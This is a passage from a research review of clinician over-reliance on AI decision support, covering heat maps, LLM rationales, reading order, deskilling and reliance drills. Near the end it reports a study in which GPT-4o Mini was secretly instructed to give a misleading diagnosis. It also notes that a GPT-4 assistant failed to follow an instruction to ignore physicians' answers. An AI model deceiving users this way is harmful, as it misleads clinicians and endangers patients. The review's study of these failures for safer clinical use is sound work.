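The order of the sessions is a serious problem, because the heat maps always came last. By then the radiologists were seeing the same mammograms for the third time. They had already worked through a session in which nearly a third of the suggestions were wrong, and a month's break does not erase any suspicion this caused. The Berlin experiments showed that seeing an automated aid fail once can make people check it more carefully. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from practice rather than the heat maps. To separate the two effects, the researchers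 could have given half of the radiologists the heat maps in the second session and taken them away in the third.

The 180 decisions came from only six radiologists, two at each level of experience, so one unusually independent reader could change a group's result considerably. The effect was also smaller after statistical adjustment. The researchers report an odds ratio of 0.56, which would lower a rate of 36.1% to about 24%, not 17.8%.

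Another difficulty is that, if the researchers altered only the category on the screen, the heat map still reflected the model's original reading. A radiologist might then have noticed a faint, harmless-looking map beside an alarming category. When a real model makes a mistake, its heat map comes from the same faulty reading and may match the wrong category perfectly. The mismatch could also have had the opposite effect, since *Fool Me Once?* gives reason to expect that an accurate map makes a wrong category more convincing.

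### Why heat maps helped some readers more

Despite these doubts, part of the difference between the two heat map experiments may be real. Judging a heat map takes much the same skill as judging the image. Pesapane's readers were breast radiologists looking at breast images, so they could judge whether a highlighted area deserved attention. Jabbour's participants were hospital generalists who had to combine an X-ray with symptoms, an examination and laboratory results.

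An experiment on chest X-rays in Rhode Island also found a benefit from marking the image. Five radiologists decided whether patients needed a CT scan, with results from a sham AI system that was wrong in 12 of 90 cases. In the four cases where the AI wrongly called a cancer normal, the radiologists missed 33.0% of the cancers when the system drew no boxes on any images and 20.7% when it drew boxes on the images it called abnormal. The cancers the AI missed were never boxed, so the researchers suggest that the boxes saved readers effort on the marked images and left more attention for the unmarked ones.

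This idea rests on only 20 readings, from five readers who each judged four cancers, and the difference amounts to two or three of them. The session with boxes also always came last, as did the heat map session in Pesapane's experiment. So in both experiments where explanations clearly reduced over-reliance, readers had extra practice before they saw the explanations.

However, repeated sessions do not always improve accuracy. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with it, and then with heat maps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI and to 88.5% with heat maps added, but the second increase was not statistically significant.

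Results in the wider literature are just as mixed. Jackson and colleagues found 13 studies that measured how explanations affect clinicians' performance with AI. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. Some of the studies that found an improvement could not have detected harm. For instance, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found that explanations made clinicians more accurate, but it tested only cases in which the AI's advice was correct.

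Many researchers also treat greater trust as a benefit in itself. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a 2024 review, found that explanations were associated with higher perceived trust in four of seven medical imaging studies. But a safeguard against over-reliance should lower trust when the AI's advice is incorrect. Jackson and colleagues cite two studies in which explanations did this and also lowered clinicians' understanding of the AI.

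Real explanations may also be harder to read than those in experiments. In the study by Prinster and Mahmood, three radiologists prepared the boxes and comparison images. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a mammography study, a senior radiologist drew the heat maps by hand. *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists’ performance in BI-RADS 4 classification* used heat maps of a model's actual activity. These mainly highlighted the edge of the tumour, while radiologists look at the lesion itself, and the readers found this unintuitive at first. The heat map alone did not make them more accurate, but a heat map shown with the software's certainty improved their accuracy by 2.8%.

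A hospital that buys software with heat maps should therefore teach clinicians what the maps can and cannot show. A map shows which area of the image influenced the model's output but not how the model interpreted that area, so a radiologist can use it to catch a suggestion based on the wrong area but not a misreading of the right one. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, a study of software that assesses how far a cancer has spread, found a similar limit in one type of explanation, which let readers check individual lesions but not how the software derived a stage from them. Practice cases should include wrong advice with a plausible map, because the map does not help clinicians detect those errors.

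### Written reasons from language models

A language model can explain itself in sentences, which seem easier to check than a coloured patch but are also more persuasive. In August 2026, Jiyoung Song and colleagues published a study in *Radiology* in which ten readers diagnosed 100 chest imaging cases with help from a language model. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes two set-ups. In one, GPT-5 worked from a radiologist's written description of the images and was right in 76% of cases. In the other, the older GPT-4o worked from the images themselves and was right in 27%.

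When the model's rationale was better, readers rejected right suggestions less often (odds ratio 0.79) but accepted wrong ones more often (odds ratio 1.71). If these ratios apply to a one-point rise in the quality score, that rise would reduce the rejection of right suggestions from a hypothetical 20% to about 16% and increase the acceptance of wrong ones from a hypothetical 40% to about 53%.

In one case, a 50-year-old woman had a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, a rare growth in the membrane around the lungs. The model wrongly suggested a synovial sarcoma and supported this with a clear description of the scan, which scored 4 out of 5 for quality. Four of the five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis. In another case, the model correctly identified a fungal infection and gave an excellent rationale. All five readers ended up with the right diagnosis, although three had started with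 a wrong one.

The researchers did not randomly assign good and bad rationales, so the quality of the writing may not fully explain why readers accepted wrong diagnoses. A wrong diagnosis that closely resembles the right one is easier to argue for well, and readers might have accepted it without any argument. Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.54).

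A Nature Medicine experiment on skin lesions tested AI advice with and without written explanations on lay people and primary care physicians. According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), wrong advice lowered lay people's accuracy by 14.6% without an explanation and by 21.1% with one. The explanations also made them more confident in their wrong answers.

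The physicians resisted better, but explanations did not improve their diagnoses more than the prediction alone did. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with explanations and by 25.8% with the prediction alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. The explanations did bring physicians' confidence closer to their actual accuracy.

The form of the explanation also matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* randomly assigned 101 physicians to work on radiology cases with no language model or with one that gave a plain answer, a list of possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy was highest with step-by-step reasoning, 12.2% higher than without the model and 7.2% higher than with the plain answer. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a trade summary, adds that this format supported more appropriate reliance.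 But higher average accuracy does not show that physicians accepted wrong advice less often.

### Recording a judgement before the advice

If an AI's explanations can make its errors more convincing, clinicians may be safer forming an opinion before they see its advice. The usual argument is that people anchor, meaning they tend to stay close to the first answer they see. A radiologist who first sees the AI's "category 4" may look for signs of cancer. If she has already recorded category 2, she has to justify to herself why she would change it.

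In Pesapane's experiment, radiologists saw the AI's category before making their decision in half of the altered cases and afterwards in the other half. Without heat maps, radiologists followed the wrong category in 36.1% of cases when it came first. When it came second, they changed a correct first reading towards the wrong category in 33.9% of cases (61 of 180).

These rates measure different things, although they are almost identical. When the advice came first, the count included radiologists who would have chosen the wrong category anyway. When the advice came second, the count included only those who started with the right answer and gave it up, but the 180 cases it was divided by may have included some in which the first reading was already wrong. If 20 first readings were wrong, for example, radiologists abandoned 61 of the remaining 160 correct ones, or 38%. Judging first clearly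 did little to stop radiologists from giving up a correct answer.

Looking at the image first offers even less protection. In the study by Prinster and Mahmood, physicians had to open the X-ray before the advice appeared, but they did not have to write down a diagnosis. When the advice was wrong, they gave the wrong diagnosis about three times in four. Some of the X-rays were difficult, and no physicians read them without advice, so wrong advice may not account for all the errors.

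Even if recording a clinician's judgement before the AI intervenes prevents few errors, the hospital can use the record to count how often the AI led clinicians to change a right answer to a wrong one, and how often it did the reverse. Agreement rates and override counts don't measure this. AuntMinnieEurope reports that Pesapane and colleagues recommend an unaided first reading with a written record, along with training on common AI failures and teaching sessions on cases where the radiologist and the AI disagreed.

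Clinicians would need to practise what to do when they disagree with the AI. Without a method, a radiologist may go with whichever side seems more confident. She could instead go back to the image and look for a feature that supports the AI's category, name it if she finds one, and keep her own reading if she doesn't. The experiments above did not test this rule, but it follows Hodder's idea of asking residents to explain each disagreement.

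### When the AI goes first

A trial with 70 American physicians gives some support for the opposite order. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, built a version of GPT-4 that compares its reasoning with the physician's. After both have assessed a case, it lists the points on which they agree and disagree, and criticises each diagnosis. The physician can then discuss the case with it.

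The researchers used the same written cases as Goh and colleagues. They randomly assigned sessions of up to five physicians to one of two orders. In the AI-first group, 27 physicians saw the AI's assessment before giving their own. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians answered using conventional resources, pasted the case and their answers into the system, and then kept or revised their answers.

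| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% | – |
| AI second | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI first | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | – |

The overall difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but the AI-first group scored 8.9% better (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient. The other group spent about a minute longer on each case, a difference that could be due to chance. It grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the procedure.

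This result does not mean that physicians judge better after seeing the AI's answer, because the AI alone had the highest score and a physician who copied its answers would have done very well. The researchers did not plant errors or measure how much wrong advice physicians accepted. Seeing the AI's answer first may have made physicians defer to it more, which raises scores when the AI is usually right and lowers them when it is wrong.

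The groups differed in more than order, because physicians in the AI-second group had given the AI their own answers, which it tended to repeat. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of AI-second cases and 3% of AI-first cases. The researchers had instructed the model to disregard the physician's answers when forming its own, but this did not always work. As with the models that adopt a physician's mistaken idea, the AI's second opinion can look like independent confirmation when it partly repeats what the physician told it.

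A hospital can keep the physician's view from influencing the AI's assessment more reliably through software design than through training. The software could run the AI on the case alone, store the result, and only then accept the physician's answer and compare the two. Until it does, physicians need to know to ask for the AI's assessment before telling it what they think, even if they have already written down their own view elsewhere.

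In the AI-second group, physicians' scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's assessment and fell in 12 (about 8%). Everett and colleagues rightly treat the declines as a safety problem that needs its own study. Most of the declines were of one point out of four, but the scores do not measure whether a real patient would have been harmed.

In 10% of AI-second cases, the system left out the joint analysis, a comparison of views meant to make physicians think. Training cannot fully solve this, but physicians could at least learn to notice when the analysis is missing and ask for it.

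### Making people stop and think

Designers can also slow the clinician down. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested this with lay people who received AI advice on a nutrition task. Some had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to ask for it, and others had to wait for it. These obstacles reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing the advice and an explanation, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding thought.

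A hospital may find it hard to keep using a design that makes clinicians enter their own judgement before seeing the AI's. Clinicians who dislike the delay will look for ways around it, such as typing any answer to see the AI's. An answer typed in two seconds would then appear in the records as a first judgement, even though it did nothing to prevent over-reliance. Training would have to explain why the delay exists, and the hospital would have to check occasionally whether first answers are sensible.

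### Withholding doubtful advice

Software can also withhold advice that is likely to mislead. Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed this for AI that reads knee scans for torn ligaments. They compared clinicians' diagnoses with and without the AI to predict which outputs would mislead them, then estimated what would happen if the software withheld those outputs. Such an estimate assumes that clinicians treat a case without advice as they did before the AI was introduced.

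Withholding the software's advice in cases where it has low certainty is worthwhile if clinicians do better on those cases without the advice than with it. In the invented example below, the software has low certainty in 20 of 100 cases.

| Invented example | Correct alone | Correct with advice |
|---|---|---|
| 80 cases with high certainty | 66 | 75 |
| 20 cases with low certainty | 14 | 12 |
| All 100 cases | 80 | 87 |

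If the software withholds its advice in the 20 uncertain cases, clinicians get 75 + 14 = 89 right, two more than with advice on everything. The gain is modest because uncertain advice is sometimes right, and clinicians lose that help. Clinicians also still see the software's confident errors, as they do with the accuracy cues and traffic lights discussed earlier.

If a mammography tool withholds an uncertain result and displays nothing, radiologists may take the empty screen as a sign that the breast is healthy. In the gaze study by Taib and colleagues, readers missed far more cancers when the software had marked nothing. Such tools should therefore display a message that they have given no assessment, and clinicians need to learn, preferably through practice cases, to look harder when they see it.

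### Accountability for disagreement

After the mammography experiment, Dratsch suggested that readers should feel accountable for their decisions. The Rhode Island experiment shows how accountability can go wrong. In one session, the researchers told the radiologists that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, so anyone could later see whether they had disagreed with the AI. In another, they said the results would be deleted.

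| When the AI was wrong | No AI | AI result deleted | AI result kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed after the AI had called the image normal | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| Healthy patients sent for a scan after the AI had called the image abnormal | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |

Radiologists followed wrong advice more often when a record of the advice would be kept, although only the difference for healthy patients was statistically significant. That difference was about two of 40 readings, so the experiment should be repeated with more radiologists. The order of the two kinds of session alternated, which makes this comparison fairer than the one with boxes. The experiment could not expose anyone to a real lawsuit, and the pressure to agree with the AI may be greater in a hospital that can be sued.

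The researchers suspect that agreeing with the AI seems legally safer when its result is on record. A radiologist who wrongly overrules an alarm leaves evidence against herself, whereas she can defend an unnecessary scan by saying she followed the software. Hospitals add to this pressure if they require written reasons for overriding the AI but not for accepting it.

Deleting the AI's results would remove some of the pressure but also destroy the evidence a hospital needs to find its mistakes. A fairer rule would require clinicians to give a brief reason in a random sample of cases, whether or not they agreed with the AI. Senior staff could then review agreements and disagreements in the same way. Trainers would need to assure clinicians that the hospital will support a well-reasoned disagreement, and managers would have to keep that promise when one turns out badly.

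### The price of fewer errors

All these designs risk making clinicians reject more right advice. Whether that is a good bargain depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose that each case has two possible answers and that recording a first judgement reduces over-reliance from 40% to 30% but raises under-reliance from 5% to 8%. If e is the share of the AI's suggestions that are wrong, the gain and the loss balance when

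10 × e = 3 × (1 − e)

e = 3 / 13, or about 23%

The error counts in this example are invented. If the AI is wrong in 30% of cases, as in Pesapane's experiment, having clinicians judge each case before they see the AI's answer would prevent 3 errors per 100 cases and cause 2.1. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, it would prevent 1 and cause 2.7. An experiment with many planted errors can therefore make a design look beneficial when it would lower accuracy in a clinic. A hospital that records clinicians' first judgements can replace the invented counts with its own.

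Some errors also do more harm than others, depending on the setting. A screening programme might accept 2.7 extra false alarms to prevent one missed cancer, while an emergency department with a long queue for scans might not. An extra minute adds little to a ten-minute diagnostic case, but for a radiologist who reads a mammogram in 25 seconds, even ten seconds for a first entry would be a large increase, adding about 17 minutes per 100 mammograms.

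A hospital can limit the extra work by asking clinicians to judge before seeing the AI's output only in some cases, such as a random tenth of mammograms or patient groups for which the software is known to do badly. The random cases would help the hospital monitor how clinicians use the AI, and a first judgement is most likely to be worth the extra work in the groups where the software does badly.

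## Whether clinicians learn from using the system

A hospital may keep its introduction to an AI system short because it expects clinicians to learn the software's weaknesses on the job. This works only if clinicians find out when the software was wrong and draw the right conclusion. In two experiments published in 2026, many participants followed wrong advice even though they saw the result after every case, which is much more feedback than clinicians get at work.

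### Physicians who saw every outcome

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) asked 223 physicians to treat fictitious patients who had an invented disease, using a drug still under development. Each physician saw 60 patients. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

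The labels were wrong, because the drug had the same effect in both groups. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without it, so the drug had no effect. At the end, physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 in the first experiment (70 minus 20) and 0 in the second.

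| | Drug that works | Useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, physicians withheld a working drug from about 13 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients. Each untreated patient was 50 percentage points less likely to recover, so six or seven fewer recovered than if all 30 had received the drug.

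After the first experiment, physicians rated the reliability of the AI's classification at 3.65 out of 5 on average, even though they had just seen 60 outcomes that contradicted it. They gave this rating only once, so it doesn't show whether their confidence changed during the experiment. Physicians who rated the AI as more reliable were not significantly more influenced by its labels when they decided whom to treat, so a hospital could not have used the ratings to identify the physicians most at risk of over-reliance.

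### Why the outcomes did not teach them

Vinas and colleagues suggest that physicians believed the labels by default and gave the drug when they expected it to work, which distorted the evidence they saw. The averages from the first experiment show how this could happen.

| Expected results per physician | Given the drug | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it | All recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
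| 30 "highly sensitive" patients | 27 | 19 | 1 | 19 |
| 30 "less sensitive" patients | 17 | 12 | 3 | 14 |

(Some rows do not add up because of rounding.) About five more patients recovered in the "highly sensitive" group only because physicians had given that group more of the drug, yet the difference seems to confirm the AI's labels. To discover the cause, a physician would have had to compare treated patients across the two groups, and about 70% of them recovered in each.

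In the second experiment, physicians instead had to compare patients who received the drug with patients who did not. They left only six or seven of the "highly sensitive" patients untreated, so they had little to compare with. A doctor who treats most patients and sees most of them recover can easily credit the drug. The same can happen in a clinic when a doctor follows the software's advice to treat, because she does not see how the patient would have done without treatment.

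Sixty patients are also a small sample. With 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, chance alone could make their recovery rates differ by up to about 28 percentage points, so a physician who still partly trusted the labels was not necessarily ignoring the evidence. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the system may have been sensible, since the disease was unfamiliar and nobody had said that the AI was experimental. However, chance is a weak explanation for the ratings of the useless drug, because over all 60 patients it could produce an apparent benefit of only about 23 points, and physicians gave average ratings of 68 and 47.

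The mistake may have little to do with AI. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in lay people in 2025, using a version of the task that did not describe the classification as AI-based. If so, teaching physicians how AI works may help less than teaching them to ask what happened to similar patients who did not get the treatment. The task was much simpler than medical practice, with no patient histories and only one decision.

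### Trust and acceptance over 21 cases

In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave participants more direct feedback. In this pilot study, 59 nurses and nine physicians each worked through one of two series of 21 vignettes, each vignette including an AI's diagnosis and recommendation. The AI was right in ten cases and wrong in 11. After accepting or rejecting each recommendation, participants learned whether it had been correct and gained or lost ten points.

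Participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected about 16% of the right ones, or 13% excluding cases in which they ran out of time. Overall they made the right decision in 66% of cases, compared with 52% if they had rejected every recommendation, so they could partly tell good advice from bad.

The published counts show no sign that participants got better at rejecting wrong advice. The first four recommendations were right. The fifth was wrong, and 28 of the 68 participants (41%) accepted it. They accepted the ten later wrong recommendations 51% of the time. The later errors may have been harder to spot, and Choudhury and colleagues did not test whether acceptance changed over time. Still, participants who had learned to catch the AI's errors should have accepted fewer of them.

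Participants' trust in the AI fell sharply at its first error in both series. Trust declined by about one point on a seven-point scale over one series, but did not decline overall in the other, even though the AI was wrong more than half the time. Before they saw the answer, participants trusted wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than right ones. They seem to have been somewhat suspicious of the wrong recommendations but often accepted them anyway.

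Every participant received feedback, so the study cannot show whether they would have done worse without it. Most of the sample were nurses, many of whom may have lacked the diagnostic experience to recognise the error. A clinician who learns from feedback that one suggestion was wrong still needs the skill to judge the next.

### How rarely feedback arrives in practice

In both experiments, participants learned the result within seconds. A clinician may wait months for an outcome, and she never hears about many patients because they move away, see another doctor or recover for unrelated reasons. The AI's errors are also much rarer at work. Suppose the software is wrong in 2% of cases and somebody eventually discovers one in four of those errors:

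discovered errors per case = 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005

On average, the software makes four errors in every 200 cases, and the clinician learns of one of them. She has about a 37% chance of having learned of no errors after 200 cases, and about a 5% chance after 600.

If she sees ten such cases a week, 200 cases take 20 weeks, and the outcomes may not be known until months later. She also can't learn much from one error about where the software tends to fail. To learn of five errors, she would need about 1,000 cases, which would take nearly two years, and the vendor may have updated the software by then.

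False alarms in screening usually come to light much sooner than missed cancers, so the errors a radiologist discovers are a biased sample. She could therefore learn from experience that the software raises too many alarms without learning that it misses cancers.

Researchers know little about whether clinicians learn from using the system over months or years. Jackson and colleagues found almost no studies that had followed clinicians over time.

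### Whether clinicians lose their own skill

Experience with AI could even make clinicians worse at catching its errors if they lose the skill to judge a case alone. The main evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma.

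Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. From then on, the centres used the software on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

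| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After its introduction, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After its introduction, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained significant after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

In the third row, detection with AI was also lower than before, although the difference was not significant after adjustment. The endoscopists may have lost skill that the software only partly replaced, or something else, such as a heavier workload, may have lowered detection on all days. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier endoscopists may have looked less carefully. The researchers had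 no data on how long each doctor spent inspecting the bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers this omission important because inspection time could have affected detection.

The number of advanced adenomas per examination also stayed the same, so the fall was mainly in less dangerous growths. Detection fell most in the centres with the highest initial rates, so part of the fall could be a return to normal after unusually good months.

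In a published reply to letters about the study, three of the researchers called it "hypothesis-generating," which is fair. Sánchez searched for direct evidence that AI erodes clinicians' skill and found only this study.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

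| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. However, the inexperienced endoscopists had not clearly learned from it. They found more polyps while the AI was marking them, but after adjustment for differences between patients, almost none of that gain remained once the AI was removed.

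This trial does not refute the Polish study. Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after they no longer had the AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days, so a loss of skill might be real but temporary. The trial was also too imprecise to rule out a drop from 28% to about 23% among the experienced endoscopists. Among the inexperienced ones, ordinary improvement over more than a year of practice could have hidden a loss.

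A three-year Japanese study also found no decline. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that, of the 53 endoscopists, those with high detection rates kept improving without AI, while those with low rates did not change significantly. But a letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that examinations without AI found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. That would be a harm of using AI, but it would not show that doctors lose skill at working without it. Patients were also not randomly assigned, so those examined without AI may have had more cancers to find.

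Together, these studies provide weak evidence of lasting skill loss, and none measured over-reliance directly. The link between the two still matters because the software gives no warning when it misses a growth, so a doctor can find it only if she is still searching for herself.

### Feedback and monitoring after launch

Since ordinary work provides so little feedback, a hospital could tell each clinician how often she rejected correct advice and how often she accepted wrong advice. One model is Zhou's endoscopy unit at Stanford, which monitors each endoscopist's detection rates and inspection times, reports them back, and tries to help those with low detection rates.

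Over-reliance figures for individual clinicians would be much less precise. At the error rates above, 1,000 cases produce about five known AI errors. A clinician who accepted two of them would have a measured over-reliance of 40%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 85%. The hospital would have to pool results for a whole department or add test cases with known answers. The pilot by Choudhury and colleagues gives little reason to expect that feedback alone will prevent over-reliance.

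Acceptance rates are easier to collect, and they can reveal extreme over-reliance if the hospital knows how often the software is wrong. A clinician who rejects only a few suggestions cannot have rejected many wrong ones:

lowest possible over-reliance = 1 − (share of all advice rejected / share of all advice that is wrong)

If the software is wrong in 10% of cases and a clinician rejects 3% of its advice, she must have accepted at least 70% of the wrong suggestions. The share may be higher, because some of the advice she rejected may have been right. This calculation doesn't help when errors are rarer than rejections. If only 2% of the advice is wrong, a clinician who rejects 3% could have caught every error or none. A sudden rise in acceptance is still worth investigating, because it may mean that clinicians have stopped checking.

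### Retraining and unaided practice

Clinicians are unlikely to notice on their own that an update has made the software worse. Suppose an update doubles the error rate from 2% to 4%, and a clinician learns of one in four errors. Over 200 cases, she would learn of two errors on average instead of one. But even without the update, she would have about a 26% chance of learning of two or more. The hospital can detect the change much sooner by running the old and new versions on the same past cases. Refresher training could then concentrate on the cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, which would take less time than repeating the original module.

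In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend periods of routine work or simulation with the AI switched off to protect clinicians' own skill. They also want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately. They distinguish automation bias from a gradual shift in skills, in which clinicians practise a task less because the software does it reliably. They consider this shift unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills clinicians need when the software is unavailable or misleading.

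Measuring unaided performance is feasible, since the Polish researchers did it from ordinary records. It is less certain that unaided practice preserves skill. After AI was introduced, the Polish endoscopists still worked without it in nearly half of their examinations, and detection fell in those examinations. If the fall was a real loss of skill, switching the software off on some days did not prevent it. Unaided practice might work better with a teacher or feedback on missed growths. The letter proposes unaided practice but does not report testing it.

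If the AI improves care, real patients also get worse care when clinicians work without it. Simulation avoids this, but clinicians may search harder when they know someone is testing them.

### Planting wrong advice to test staff

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes that organisations put mistakes into AI advice to see whether staff reject them. It compares these reliance drills with phishing simulations, in which a company sends its employees fake scam emails.

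A hospital would first choose a serious but not obvious error for the drill, then assess the risk to patients. Afterward, it would check that nobody was harmed and explain to the clinician what had happened. A clinician who missed the error would get a warning and, if the problem continued, a course on techniques such as checklists. If many clinicians failed, the hospital might change how they work or stop using the AI.

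It is easy to make a chatbot give a wrong diagnosis. Hunter and colleagues gave GPT-4o Mini a case of a breathless woman with an unusual heart sound and secretly instructed it to mislead the user. Its answer was a narrowed heart valve, but the correct answer was a hole between the heart's upper chambers. Without the instruction, the model usually answered correctly.

Drills would give clinicians feedback they seldom get at work. If a hospital planted one error in every 100 cases and revealed it afterwards, the clinician in the earlier example would learn of three errors in 200 cases instead of one. The Berlin experiments suggest that seeing an aid fail can make people check it more carefully. Hunter and colleagues propose drills but did not test them on clinicians. They describe experiments that could show whether drills are worth the investment.

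The most serious objection is that a planted error could affect a patient's care. Suppose a hospital plants 1,000 errors a year, clinicians accept 40% of them, and the safeguards fail to stop 1% of those in time. Four patients a year would receive care based on advice the hospital knew was wrong. Hunter and colleagues suggest not running drills during emergencies, letting some doctors suspend them, and using a separate test environment when the danger is too great. Even a harmless drill raises the question of whether patients should know that their hospital sometimes gives their doctor false information.

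Hunter and colleagues warn that drills may also make staff anxious about being tricked, or lead them to reject too much good advice or turn to AI tools that the hospital does not monitor. Punishing staff who fail a drill would make all of these reactions more likely.

Setting the pass mark is also difficult. In one example, Hunter and colleagues flag a medical student who misses a single planted mistake. But a clinician who accepts only 20% of wrong advice would still have about a 67% chance of missing at least one error in five drills. Missing an error also doesn't always mean over-reliance, which Hunter and colleagues define as following advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. A student who could not have made the diagnosis alone needs to learn more medicine, and a warning about AI would not help her.

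A radiology department could avoid much of the danger by adding old mammograms with known outcomes to the day's reading list, some with AI suggestions altered to be wrong and some with correct ones. Radiologists would know that the list includes such cases, but not which ones they are. No patient would be waiting for the result, and the department could count how often radiologists accepted wrong advice and rejected correct advice.
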